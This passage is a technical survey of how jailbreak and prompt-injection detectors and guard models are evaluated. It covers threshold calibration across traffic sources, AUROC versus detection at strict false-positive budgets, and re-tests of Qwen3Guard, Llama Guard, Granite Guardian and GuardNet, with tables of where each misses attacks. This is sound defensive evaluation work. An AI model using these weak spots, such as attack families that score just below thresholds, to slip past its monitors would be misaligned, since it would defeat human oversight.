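Tehabsim and colleagues isolated the effect of the reference bank by redrawing only the bank and keeping the test prompts and the anomaly detector's randomness fixed. Detection still ranged from 0% to 100%. They do not claim the bank is always the main source of variation, because the differences between banks did not consistently exceed the uncertainty from sampling prompts.

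The SAA prompts in the release all contain the same underlying request, so they tend to get similar scores. A small change in the scores or the threshold can move nearly all of them from missed to caught.

The team also tested 850 different requests in the same style. MTK caught 99.9% of them on Mistral but only 11.2% on Llama 2, 1.8% on Vicuna and 0.7% on Llama 3. These rates are close to those for the original SAA prompts, so the misses are not specific to one request. On the three models with low detection, SAA prompts have fewer harmful references among their nearest neighbors than ordinary benign prompts.

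In another experiment, the team replaced 200 of the 800 harmful references with prompts that resembled SAA but did not appear in the test. They then reset the threshold to meet the same 5% budget. The table gives averages over three banks.

| Language model | SAA caught, original bank | SAA caught, changed bank | Other families caught, original bank | Other families caught, changed bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
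| Llama 2 | 4.0% | 70.6% | 61.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama 3 | 0.2% | 100% | 78.5% | 72.7% |
| Mistral | 43.8% | 32.4% | 47.2% | 9.5% |
| Vicuna | 1.1% | 100% | 56.3% | 49.2% |

When they replaced the same references with ordinary harmful prompts instead, SAA detection stayed below 1% on Llama 3 and Vicuna. A bank that shares a template with the test attacks can therefore raise detection from almost nothing to 100%, even if no prompt appears in both. The change lowered detection of the other families on every model and of SAA on Mistral.

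Even a few references can affect AUROC. The bank for Llama 2's released seed contains three harmful "prompts" that are really formatting errors in the source dataset, and they often rank close to SAA prompts. Across 50 banks, the AUROC on SAA rose with the number of these errors in the bank (rank correlation 0.83), and replacing the errors with ordinary harmful prompts lowered it. The three entries may have helped Llama 2's seed reach second place, though they had little effect on detection at the 5% budget.

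### A 5% budget on real user prompts

Tehabsim and colleagues next set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of 200 benign prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. They then applied the same thresholds to 500 benign prompts from ToxicChat, written by real chatbot users. The table shows the share of ToxicChat prompts that each detector flagged.

| Detector | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
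|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Perplexity filter | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

MTK's false-positive rate was between 2.3 and 5.4 times the budget. Some of the excess could be chance, because a threshold set on 200 prompts is imprecise. But if Dolly and ToxicChat prompts were interchangeable, the measured rate would stay below about 9% in 95% of cases, and 16 of the 20 results exceed that.

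The team also checked whether the calibration set was simply too small. They had another threshold for MTK, set on about 1,000 separate ToxicChat prompts, which kept the FPR close to 5%. Those prompts were both more numerous than the Dolly prompts and of the right kind, so the team reset the threshold using only as many ToxicChat prompts as they had used from Dolly. The FPR was still lower than with the Dolly threshold, so the kind of prompt explains the gap better than the number of prompts does.

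A form of leakage causes part of the problem for MTK and the linear probe. Dolly supplies 300 of the 800 benign prompts in the reference bank, which is also the probe's training data. The team removed exact overlaps from the calibration set, but the remaining Dolly prompts still resembled the references and got low scores. This made the threshold too low for other traffic. GradSafe and the perplexity filter don't use that bank but also exceeded the budget, so source shift must contribute too.

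The low threshold also made detection look better. On Llama 2, MTK caught an average of 96.5% of attacks with the Dolly threshold and 57.0% with the ToxicChat one. For the GCG family, it caught 92.9% with the Dolly threshold, close to the 95% in the original paper, but only 42.9% with the ToxicChat threshold. That comparison used only 42 prompts, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

These results show what would happen if a company calibrated MTK on curated instructions and then opened it to the public. They do not show that Zhang and colleagues calculated their main results incorrectly, because their main evaluation already used benign ToxicChat prompts. The released code also omits the step that sets the threshold, so the re-run could only approximate that step.

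### Thresholds also shift between real sources

The Dolly thresholds did no better on WildChat, where 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and language model exceeded the 5% budget. Removing prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak made little difference. Thresholds transferred better between ToxicChat and WildChat, but not exactly.

Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, measured a similar mismatch with much larger samples. He set the thresholds of seven monitors, including Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, to flag 1% of 10,000 WildChat prompts. The same thresholds flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another collection of real conversations. Thresholds that flagged 1% of LMSYS prompts flagged only 0.2% to 0.5% of WildChat prompts. With 10,000 calibration prompts, sampling error is too small to explain these differences. The collections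 differ in obvious ways. For example, 46% of prompts in the WildChat sample are in English, compared with 79% in the LMSYS sample.

Jacob and colleagues had seen the same problem in January 2025 when they moved thresholds from one kind of traffic to another. They trained one version of PromptShield without chatbot conversations, set its thresholds on prompts from LLM-based applications, and then measured the FPR on conversations.

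| FPR on application prompts | FPR on conversations | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.15% | 2.2 |
| 0.5% | 1.25% | 2.5 |
| 0.1% | 0.38% | 3.8 |
| 0.05% | 0.32% | 6.4 |

The proportional error grows with stricter budgets, as the simple model of shifted scores predicts. Adding conversations to the training data reduced the FPR at the strictest threshold to 0.06%.

Benign prompts that resemble attacks are a harder test. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) ran released prompt-injection detectors at fixed thresholds on NotInject, a set of harmless prompts containing words common in injections. The second version of ProtectAI's detector flagged 46% of them, and two versions of Meta's Prompt-Guard flagged 19% and 13%. Ordinary traffic contains fewer such prompts, so these rates do not predict the FPR in deployment.

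*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) tested probes that screen the tool outputs an AI agent reads, and compared each attack with the same conversation minus the injection. At the default threshold, standard probes still flagged 41% to 80% of the clean conversations, depending on the language model. Adding clean conversations and harmless look-alikes to the training data reduced this to between 4% and 27% in familiar applications.

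The usual test had not revealed the problem, because a classifier using only text lengths and position in the conversation could reach an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 on it. Recalibration also helped considerably. With a threshold set on normal traffic, the standard probes caught a median of 91% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, compared with 95% for the retrained probes.

### A high AUROC with few attacks caught

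With its threshold set on ToxicChat, MTK caught only 11.4% of SAA attacks on Llama 2, despite an AUROC of 0.942. That AUROC means that, on average, 5.8% of benign prompts score higher than an attack. The threshold flagged 5.4% of benign prompts in the test, so an attack with an average rank would score just below it and be missed.

Detection was 11.4% at this FPR, whereas an AUROC of 0.942 would correspond to about 73% if the scores of attacks and benign prompts followed normal curves of equal width. The SAA scores are bunched just below the threshold, so lowering it until the FPR reached 7.6% raised detection to 100% and added 11 false alarms among 500 benign prompts.

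AUROC can rank two attack families in the opposite order from their detection rates. On the same language model, the PAIR family has a slightly lower AUROC than SAA (0.936), yet MTK caught 76.8% of PAIR attacks. In 11 of the 16 combinations of detector and language model, excluding the perplexity filter, at least one large family had an AUROC of 0.85 or more and a detection rate below 20%. This still holds for nine combinations when SAA is left out.

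All detection rates were low at a 1% budget. The table compares MTK with the linear probe, a logistic regression trained on MTK's reference prompts. Each figure is an average over the twelve families.

| Language model | MTK AUROC | Probe AUROC | MTK, 5% budget | Probe, 5% budget | MTK, 1% budget | Probe, 1% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.935 | 0.950 | 57.0% | 70.5% | 12.5% | 36.3% |
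| Llama 3 | 0.962 | 0.938 | 74.2% | 68.3% | 17.4% | 41.6% |
| Mistral | 0.943 | 0.881 | 60.8% | 50.6% | 16.0% | 28.6% |
| Vicuna | 0.912 | 0.889 | 55.4% | 40.3% | 36.9% | 18.8% |

The probe's 41.6% on Llama 3 was the highest average for any detector that uses a model's internals. On Llama 3 and Mistral, MTK leads on AUROC and at the 5% budget, but the much simpler probe catches more attacks at 1%. MTK's apparent lead on Vicuna at 1% is unreliable because MTK flagged 2.0% of the 500 benign test prompts there and the probe flagged 1.2%, a difference of only four false alarms.

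Zhang and colleagues reported detection rates at FPRs below 5% for only one attack family, GCG, where MTK caught 74% of attacks at a 1% FPR. The re-run's averages suggest this result was not typical. Tehabsim and colleagues caution against using their results to rank the detectors, since they had to adapt HiddenDetect and write their own version of GradSafe for three of the models.

The perplexity filter had an average AUROC below 0.6 on every model, yet caught all the SAA prompts on three models at the 1% budget. A company that discarded it because of its AUROC would lose a detector that takes little compute and catches attacks the others mostly miss.

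### Other re-runs and very low false-positive rates

An earlier re-run found an even larger gap between published and measured detection. Meta reported that PromptGuard caught 71% of attacks at a 1% FPR, but on Jacob and colleagues' benchmark it caught 12.8% at about that rate. The attacks and the benign prompts both differed, so it's unclear which caused the drop. PromptGuard's labels were also poorly documented, and after consulting its developers, Jacob and colleagues counted its "jailbreak" label as a detection of prompt injection.

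*False Sense of Security* (2025) reproduced the near-perfect results of probes that detect malicious inputs, with accuracy above 98% on familiar data. On data from other sources, accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points. The fall could be due to a badly placed threshold, a weaker ability to rank malicious inputs above benign ones, or both.

Jacob and colleagues held out about 1,000 of their 20,000 training prompts to choose the best checkpoint. They also found that the final detector's performance varied with the random choice of held-out prompts, mostly at extremely low FPRs. They give no figures for this variation, but say that PromptShield beat the existing detectors whichever split they used.

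Their test of training-set size suggests how unstable such results can be. At a 1% FPR, a model trained on 20,000 examples caught 94.8% of attacks, against 89.6% for one trained on 5,000. At 0.05%, the model trained on less data caught more, 50.7% against 47.5%. The test had about 24,000 prompts, so a 0.05% FPR allows at most 12 false alarms, and the three-point reversal is weak evidence that less data is better.

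*TRACE: Temporal Risk Assessment and Concept Editing for Safer Language Generation* shows that the FPR can vary between seeds even when the AUROC barely changes. The paper reports results for a detector trained with three seeds, each of which also changed the data split. On one dataset, the AUROC averaged 0.975 with a standard deviation of 0.001, while the FPR at a threshold of 0.5 averaged 3.5% with a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points. All three runs reused one learned component, so retraining the whole system could produce more variation.

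Some guards can change their verdicts between runs even without retraining. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which reasons about a written policy before answering, gives many prompts a score of almost exactly 1. Karne found that a 1% false positive rate required a threshold within a hundred-millionth of 1, where numerical noise decides some verdicts. The verdict changed between runs at the same threshold on 17% to 25% of requests, so he used the majority vote of three runs.

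## Independent tests of released guard models

Most users download a guard model already trained, often on data that its developer hasn't published. Outsiders can't change how the model's training and test data were split, but they can write new prompts and compare the guard's results on them with its results on public benchmarks.

### From 91% on public prompts to 34% on new ones

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, November 2025) compared ten guards' accuracy on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new prompts. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but scored only 33.8% on the new ones. IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 5B had the smallest drop, from 56.2% to 49.7%.

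The public prompts come from two collections of jailbreaks, a set of ordinary conversations and JailbreakBench. Young wrote the new prompts for the study. They fall into nine categories, most with only ten prompts. A guard should refuse 135 of the new prompts and allow the other 10. Expert annotators set these labels with a Cohen's kappa of 0.89 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

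Young gives a margin of error of 8.2 points for the new prompts, so Qwen3Guard's accuracy on prompts like these is probably between 26% and 42%. Its drop is far too large to be due to chance. Granite's drop of 6.5 points is smaller than the margin, so it could be due to chance. The margin covers only the sampling of prompts, not the possibility that another author would have written easier or harder ones. The paper's narrower intervals, such as 83.4% to 87.1% for Qwen3Guard's overall accuracy of 85.3%, cover all 1,445 prompts, so they mostly describe performance on the public ones.

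### Four explanations for the drop

The simplest explanation is the mix of prompts. About 38% of the public prompts are benign, compared with 7% of the new ones. A program that never flagged anything would be 38% accurate on the public prompts and 7% accurate on the new ones, a gap of more than 31 points even though the program is the same.

Young reports each guard's accuracy on all attacks and on all new prompts. These totals can be used to separate the two kinds of prompt, but they give only a range for the share of attacks caught, because the paper doesn't report how many of the ten new benign prompts each guard got right.

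| Guard | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Attacks caught, public | Attacks caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |

Llama Guard 3 8B lost 26 points of accuracy but caught about the same share of the public and new attacks, so the mix explains nearly all of its drop. The same is true of Granite Guardian 3.2 5B. The mix explains little of Qwen3Guard's drop, because that guard caught 90% of the public attacks but about a third of the new ones.

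Young suggests that Qwen3Guard may have memorized public benchmarks, but says the study can't prove it. *TRACE*, the benchmark for reasoning models, lists the guard's training data as 1.19 million examples that Alibaba collected in-house, so outsiders can't check for overlap. Memorization also doesn't extend to all public prompts. The guards as a group made errors on 57% and 55% of the prompts in the two public jailbreak collections. At least seven of the ten guards failed on each of 291 prompts, and at least half of these must be public because only 145 prompts in the study were new.

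A third explanation is that the new prompts are harder. Most public attacks are openly harmful or use a familiar jailbreak, but Young designed many of the new prompts to look like legitimate professional requests. He acknowledges that this may have biased the set toward attacks he expected to succeed.

The new prompts may also use a different definition of harm. Some of the prompts that a guard should refuse are about a shop's refund policy, which is outside the usual harm categories. One borderline prompt is a safety question about which household chemicals not to mix, and the scoring counts a "safe" verdict on borderline prompts as a missed attack. The high kappa means that the annotators agreed with each other, not that they applied the policy that Alibaba trained its guard to follow.

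Young's design can separate only the first explanation from the others. Memorization, difficulty and the definition of harm change together between the two sets. Testing new prompts as blunt as the public ones would have isolated the effect of memorization, and relabeling the prompts under each guard's own policy would have isolated that of the definition of harm.

### Unreadable answers and a third label

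Granite Guardian 3.2 5B's small drop is weak evidence that it generalizes well. Young reports that it classified 49.9% of attacks correctly and allowed only 12.5%. For the remaining 38%, the guard apparently gave answers that his script couldn't parse as either verdict, and he seems to have counted these as errors. Among attacks with a readable verdict, the guard caught about 80%. In 11.1% of all its responses, it answered the prompt as a chatbot would instead of classifying it. That would be a serious fault in deployment, but a mismatch between the guard and Young's instructions could also have caused it.

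Qwen3Guard poses a different problem because it has three labels: safe, controversial and unsafe. Young doesn't say how he counted "controversial". In their May 2026 comparison of 14 guards, Harsh and colleagues measured how much this choice affects the results of the 4B version of Qwen3Guard.

| How "controversial" is counted | Recall | Precision | FPR | Rank by recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As safe | 46.8% | 89.1% | 7% | 10th of 14 |
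| As unsafe | 84.0% | 68.8% | 46% | 1st of 14 |

The recall, the precision and the number of prompts in each class determine the false-positive rates. Choosing between these two rows is effectively choosing a threshold. Harsh and colleagues used the second row for their ranking.

### How larger benchmarks compare

Harsh and colleagues tested far more prompts than Young, but 85% of them come from RealToxicityPrompts, which has automatic toxicity labels. Results on the other datasets differ sharply. Qwen Guard caught all 103 HarmBench prompts but only 55% of the 154 StrongREJECT prompts. The next four guards in the ranking each caught every StrongREJECT prompt. Although both sets consist of plainly harmful requests, a guard's score on one can poorly predict its score on the other.

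*GuardBench* (Bassani and Sanchez, 2024) combines 40 datasets in five languages. It excludes RealToxicityPrompts because its labels are automatic, and it leaves out jailbreak texts, keeping only the underlying harmful requests. According to IBM Research's *IBM's safety checkers top a new AI benchmark*, Granite Guardian 3.2 5B ranked third on the GuardBench leaderboard, and the top four Granite models scored 85% to 86%. The best guards from Nvidia and Meta scored 76% to 82%.

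The same Granite guard had an overall accuracy of 55.5% in Young's test. The two results are compatible because the tests measure different things. At least 700 of Young's 935 attacks are jailbreaks, which GuardBench excludes. Also, 19 of GuardBench's 40 datasets contain only unsafe items, so a guard that flagged everything would get a perfect score on them. That favors a guard that flags readily, and Granite Guardian 3.2 5B wrongly refused 25.7% of the benign prompts in Young's test.

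A fourth comparison, Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, averages F1 over WildGuardTest, ToxicChat and XSTest, with 7,232 prompts in total. Artificial Analysis, which benchmarks AI models, ran it with NVIDIA, whose guards are among those tested. The average weights the three datasets equally, although only about 7% of ToxicChat's prompts are toxic and 44% of XSTest's are unsafe. A guard that flagged every prompt would get an F1 of 0.13 on ToxicChat and 0.62 on XSTest, so the average combines scores with very different baselines.

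The developers' declared training data overlaps with some of these tests.

| Comparison | Test prompts | Overlap with declared training data |
|---|---|---|
| *TRACE* | Harmful prompts from S-Eval, benign ones from WildChat | Alibaba trained Octopus on S-Eval |
| Artificial Analysis | WildGuardTest, ToxicChat, XSTest | WildGuard's training data, WildGuardTrain, comes from the same collection as WildGuardTest |
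| Harsh and colleagues | RealToxicityPrompts, BeaverTails, StrongREJECT, HarmBench | None named for the six guards that *TRACE* also lists |
| Bassani and Sanchez | 40 datasets, including AdvBench, BeaverTails and XSTest | Unknown for Granite, because IBM's article describes its training data only in general terms |

An empty entry for overlap is only weak evidence that there was none. Harsh and colleagues tested six of the guards that *TRACE* tested. Four of these were trained wholly or partly on in-house data, and the other two on named collections, which may include requests from older datasets.

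Alibaba trained Octopus on 200,000 examples from S-Eval, and the harmful prompts in *TRACE* are a random 1% of S-Eval's. Despite this overlap, Octopus ranked 11th of 18 on prompts, with an F1 of 82.6%. PolyGuard 8B came first with 91.2% and Qwen3Guard 8B second with 88.4%. Training on a benchmark's source evidently doesn't guarantee a high rank. *TRACE* also relabeled every prompt by a majority vote of three language models, so some labels may differ from those Octopus learned.

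### When the default threshold hides a guard's ability

A test can also make a guard look worse than it is. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, December 2025) tested guards on prompts and responses in English and seven Southeast Asian languages, and varied the threshold for three of them. For ShieldGemma 9B and Llama Guard 3 8B, F1 was highest at a threshold of about 0.1 and fell as the threshold rose, so the usual threshold of 0.5 understated how well these guards could perform.

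If the guards' scores were calibrated, F1 on a balanced test would peak at a threshold between 0.33 and 0.5, by Lipton and colleagues' rule that the best threshold is half the highest F1. Most of this benchmark is balanced, so a peak near 0.1 suggests that at least a third of the items scoring about 0.1 are harmful, and that the scores are too low to read as probabilities.

Many testers use the 0.5 threshold without saying so. When they record a guard's answer of "safe" or "unsafe", they are recording whichever word the model gave the higher probability. If nearly all the probability falls on those two words, this is the same as using a threshold of 0.5. Young, Harsh and colleagues, and Artificial Analysis all scored guards on such answers.

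The table shows how three guards performed on tests that use their verdicts and on one test that uses their scores at every threshold. The last column gives the AUPRC on general English prompts, which Tasawong and colleagues took from JailbreakBench, Aegis 2 and WildGuardMix.

| Guard | Attacks caught, Young | Benign allowed, Young | F1 on prompts, *TRACE* | AUPRC, Tasawong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
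| Qwen3Guard 8B | 82.0% | 91.2% | 88.4% | 94.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 21.8% | 97.3% | 73.1% | 93.9% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 32.2% | 95.9% | 60.5% | 86.0% |

Llama Guard 3 8B and Qwen3Guard have nearly the same AUPRC. In Young's test, Llama Guard caught about a quarter as many attacks as Qwen3Guard but raised fewer false alarms, as a guard with too high a threshold would. The AUPRC comparison used different prompts from Young's test, so the threshold may not explain the whole difference. Rerunning Young's test using the guards' scores would show how much of the difference remains when both guards have the same false-positive rate.

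Researchers disagree about which measure to rank guards by. Bassani and Sanchez use F1 on their leaderboard because they found that AUPRC favors precision and hides poor recall. Tasawong and colleagues use AUPRC because it doesn't depend on one threshold. A guard that ranks harmful prompts above safe ones but gives them low scores will do well on AUPRC and badly on F1 at the default threshold. A deployer who keeps the default gets the F1 result, and would need to choose a good threshold to get the performance that AUPRC describes.

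An AUROC computed from a guard's verdicts instead of its scores describes only one threshold, so it doesn't show how well the guard could perform at others and isn't comparable with an AUROC computed from scores. Harsh and colleagues appear to have used verdicts, because their AUROC for each guard equals the average of its accuracy on unsafe and on safe prompts. Qwen Guard's 0.689, for example, is the average of 84% and 54%.

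Lowering every guard's threshold to 0.1 would not work in general. Tasawong and colleagues found the peak using the test labels, and the best threshold could differ on other data. In *TRACE*, the ShieldGemma guards flagged too many safe prompts at their default setting, so a lower threshold would have produced even more false positives. Harsh and colleagues found the opposite error in the 2B version, which missed 55% of unsafe prompts.

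### Tuned detectors against untuned rivals

Researchers who introduce a new detector often choose its threshold using data from the benchmark they will report, but run rival guard models at their default thresholds. This biases the comparison even if they tune on validation data and keep the test data separate, because their detector's threshold suits that benchmark and the rivals' thresholds may not.

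Suppose two equally good detectors both follow the earlier model of normally distributed scores, with an AUROC of 0.92. The researchers tune the threshold of one for F1 on a balanced test. The other keeps its default threshold, which falls at the average attack score.

| Detector | Attacks caught | FPR | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned | 88% | 20% | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Left at default | 50% | 2.3% | 0.66 | 0.92 |

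The tuned detector scores 18 points higher on F1, although it is no better at telling attacks from benign prompts. A reader who sees only F1 can't distinguish that gap from a real improvement.

A guard's prompt template can matter as much as its threshold. Young ran five guards with seven templates each. Qwen3Guard's accuracy varied by only one point, but ShieldGemma 2B's ranged from 48.6% with a generic template to 69.3% with one modeled on PromptGuard's. ShieldGemma's own template gave 63.2%. Researchers who try several templates for their own detector but use a generic one for ShieldGemma could therefore gain up to 20 points over ShieldGemma from that choice.

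Some guards have no complete default setup because the user has to supply a policy. Artificial Analysis wrote a broad policy for each of ShieldGemma 9B, a newer Granite guard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard. It used each policy unchanged on all three datasets and published the text, so readers can judge whether a guard did badly because of its instructions. But ShieldGemma's task was broader than the one Google designed it for, because its policy covers more kinds of harm than the four that Google advertises.

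Giving every detector the same chance to be tuned removes most of this advantage. *GuardNet*, a 2026 paper on a new detector, does something similar by ranking rival detectors by their best F1 across many thresholds. Another solution is to compare detectors at the same false-positive rate. This would have been essential for the ProtectAI and Deepset detectors, whose default settings led to opposite errors in Fomin's test.

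Equal tuning makes a comparison fairer, but the thresholds may still fail on new data. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tested a text-similarity filter for AI agents, using a threshold that flagged none of 192 benign calibration replies from either of two models. On new request templates and source formats, the same threshold flagged 15 of 192 benign replies from one model (7.8%) and 69 of 192 from the other (35.9%). Sampling error can't explain either result, because zero false alarms in 192 independent replies implies that the true rate on similar replies should be below about 1.6%. The threshold also reduced the filter's detections for the first model from 11 of 19 to 1 of 19. A competing classifier tuned this way would look worse than at a looser setting and still exceed its false-positive budget.

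### Guards that score almost everything zero or one

Tuning the threshold hardly helps some guards because almost none of their scores fall between the extremes. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, July 2026) examined GuardReasoner-VL-3B, a guard for text and images that writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. Na found that 99.8% of the guard's verdict scores were at zero or one. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the guard kept only about a tenth of its recall.

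An example shows how saturation causes such a loss. Suppose a guard gives a score of exactly 1 to 85% of attacks and 10% of benign prompts, and a score of 0 to everything else. Every threshold between 0 and 1 then gives 85% recall and a 10% FPR. To reach a 1% FPR, the deployer would have to ignore nine out of ten flags, but the flagged prompts all have the same score, so the scores can't be used to choose among them. If the deployer chose at random, the guard would catch 8.5% of attacks, a tenth of its original recall. Its F1 on a balanced test at the default threshold would still be 0.87.

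The likely cause is that the guard gives its verdict after its reasoning. Once it has written an argument that a prompt is harmful, the word "harmful" is almost certain to follow, however doubtful the case was at the start. Sampling several chains of reasoning and averaging the verdicts would probably recover little of that uncertainty for GuardReasoner-VL-3B, because Na found that resampling the reasoning changed only 2.5% of its verdicts on text and 7.8% on images.

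*Reasoning's Razor* (2025) had already reported that reasoning can improve a detector's accuracy while reducing its recall at strict false-positive rates. Karne had difficulty setting a 1% threshold for gpt-oss-safeguard, another reasoning guard, which is consistent with that finding.

Guards that don't write out their reasoning can also have extreme scores. Tasawong and colleagues labeled items "sensitive" when annotators reached no clear majority, and expected guards to give them middling scores. All three models they examined tended to score these items as clearly safe or clearly harmful. Changing the threshold made little difference to F1 for one of them, Gemma 3 27B, a general language model used as a guard. F1 can stay this stable because few scores lie between the thresholds, so stability is not necessarily a sign of robustness.

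Na's result needs some caution because the paper proposes a rival guard, ResponseGuard, and tests only one reasoning guard on one family of benchmarks. ResponseGuard produces its score in a single step, and its probabilities differ from its actual accuracy by an average of 4.3 points. Its F1 on harmful responses was also slightly higher, at 77.3% against 76.6%. But Na doesn't report ResponseGuard's recall at a 1% FPR, so the paper doesn't show that the guard's smoother scores catch more attacks at that rate. When ResponseGuard checked answers sentence by sentence at a threshold of 0.5, it interrupted 28.5% of the benign ones.

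## What detector papers disclose about their own choices

Readers who can't rerun a detector can sometimes work out from its paper how much the developers' choices raised the score. Three papers from 2026 include enough detail for this, all written by people with a stake in the detector. *GuardNet* comes from ten researchers at Quickium Technology, a Brazilian company. Goehausen and Sousa are engineers at Constellation Network, which sells Gate AI, the detector they evaluate. Corll (2026), in *The Mirror Design Pattern*, describes a filter built for Parapet, an open-source security system.

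### GuardNet's threshold

GuardNet averages the scores of three small neural networks and flags a prompt if the average exceeds a threshold. The team tested it on 50 prompts that a language model had written for them. Raising the threshold from the default 0.5 to 0.65 increased F1 from 0.77 to 0.92, with the same networks and prompts.

The gain from tuning the threshold came from only about ten prompts. The F1 scores reported for successive versions of GuardNet are consistent with a test set of 20 attacks and 30 benign prompts. If so, an F1 of 0.92 means that GuardNet caught 18 attacks and raised one false alarm, compared with about ten false alarms at the default threshold. One more missed attack or false alarm would have lowered F1 by two to three points. A 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from 68% to 99%.

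The paper gives three accounts of where its 0.65 threshold came from. In the methods section, the team reports calibrating it on "the validation set". According to a chart caption, the F1 scores are the highest the team found by trying thresholds on the 50 prompts. A note to the results on a second test set mentions "a separate hold-out set".

These accounts are compatible if the 50 prompts are the validation set, as one passage implies, and "separate" means separate from the second test set. In that case, the team tuned the threshold on the same prompts that produced the 0.92. They call the 50-prompt test a feasibility probe, acknowledge that the prompts may reproduce publicly known attacks, and warn that tuning a threshold on the final test set gives overly optimistic results.

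The 50 prompts also guided the design. At least eight versions of GuardNet were scored on them, and the final version scored highest. The paper describes the last two versions identically, with the same three networks, averaging and threshold, yet their F1 scores are 0.87 and 0.92. With 20 attacks and 30 benign prompts, that difference amounts to one more attack caught and one fewer false alarm.

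The second test, which the team calls a blind evaluation, used 200 JailbreakBench prompts, half of them harmful. GuardNet caught 85% of the harmful prompts and flagged 53% of the benign ones, for an F1 of 0.714, compared with 0.667 for flagging every prompt. But the team found this score by trying different thresholds on these same prompts, and the best threshold was 0.80. At GuardNet's actual threshold of 0.65, its false positive rate must be at least 53% and its F1 at most 0.714.

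Threshold calibration can't explain the drop from 0.92 to 0.714, although the team takes the drop as a sign of how important calibration is. Each score already uses the best threshold for its own test set. GuardNet's AUROC also fell, from 0.947 to 0.747, so it ranked the blind prompts less well.

A more likely cause is that the blind test involves a different task. Corll inspected a set of paraphrased JailbreakBench prompts after two injection detectors caught only about 21% of them. The prompts were direct requests for harmful content, with no attempt to override instructions or assign the model a role. GuardNet is designed mainly to catch such attempts, so its poor result on plain requests is weak evidence of how it would handle new injections.

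### Baselines without a full sweep

The GuardNet team ranks eight detectors on the blind test by the highest F1 each reaches in a threshold sweep. The table lists seven of them and a program that flags everything.

| Detector | Listed maximum F1 | Harmful prompts caught | FPR | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.828 | 87% | 19% | 0.839 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.807 | 91% | 8% | 0.864 |
| GuardNet | 0.714 | 85% | 53% | 0.747 |
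| Deepset | 0.701 | 81% | 50% | 0.650 |
| *Flag everything* | 0.667 | 100% | 100% | 0.500 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.428 | 28% | 3% | 0.802 |
| Jackhhao | 0.137 | 8% | 9% | 0.574 |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.000 | 0% | 1% | 0.600 |

A full sweep includes a threshold low enough to flag everything, which gives an F1 of 0.667 on a balanced test, so every detector's maximum F1 should be at least that high. Three detectors are listed with lower scores, so the team can't have fully swept their thresholds.

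The GuardNet paper explains that general language models such as Qwen gave only yes-or-no decisions, so they had no threshold to tune. That reason doesn't apply to Jackhhao's and ProtectAI's classifiers, because the paper plots their results at many thresholds. Both have an AUROC near 0.6 and would probably reach an F1 of about 0.67 at their best thresholds. GuardNet's lead over ProtectAI would then be about five points instead of 71.

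The explanation is also doubtful for Qwen. A single operating point with Qwen's error rates would give an AUROC of 0.625, but the reported value is 0.802, so the team must have had more detailed scores. If those scores followed normal curves of equal width, Qwen's best F1 would be about 0.74, which would put it ahead of GuardNet. Llama's row is also inconsistent, because its error rates imply an F1 of about 0.915 instead of the reported 0.807.

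AUROC gives a fairer comparison among the specialized classifiers. GuardNet scores higher than the other three. However, with 200 prompts, each AUROC has a standard error of nearly four points, so GuardNet's ten-point lead over Deepset is less certain than its leads over the other two.

The team reads ProtectAI's result of 0.000 as evidence of memorization, because the same detector had a perfect F1 on the 50 generated prompts. The result is at least as likely to reflect the detector's purpose and default threshold. In Fomin's tests, the detector also caught none of the plain harmful requests.

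### What per-dataset tuning adds for Gate AI

Goehausen and Sousa criticize developers who tune a separate threshold for each dataset. They chose a single threshold for all 16 of their public datasets (12,111 prompts) by maximizing F1 while keeping the overall false positive rate at or below 1%. At that threshold, Gate AI caught 95.4% of attacks and had an F1 of 97.4%. About 73% of the prompts are attacks, so flagging every prompt would give an F1 of 84.4%.

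Some of the comparisons with competitors use a threshold retuned on one dataset to reach a particular false positive rate, so the results show how much per-dataset tuning can add to a score.

| Dataset | Prompts | F1, single threshold | F1, retuned | FPR after retuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA | 125 | 80.2% | 91.9% | 0.0% |
| ILION-Bench | 400 | 74.6% | 83.6% | 7.9% |
| Deepset | 662 | 90.8% | 91.7% | 1.2% |
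| GenTel, jailbreaks | 1,000 | 97.6% | 98.5% | 1.0% |
| GenTel, goal hijacking | 1,000 | 99.0% | 99.5% | 1.0% |
| GenTel, prompt leaking | 1,000 | 99.7% | 99.5% | 1.0% |

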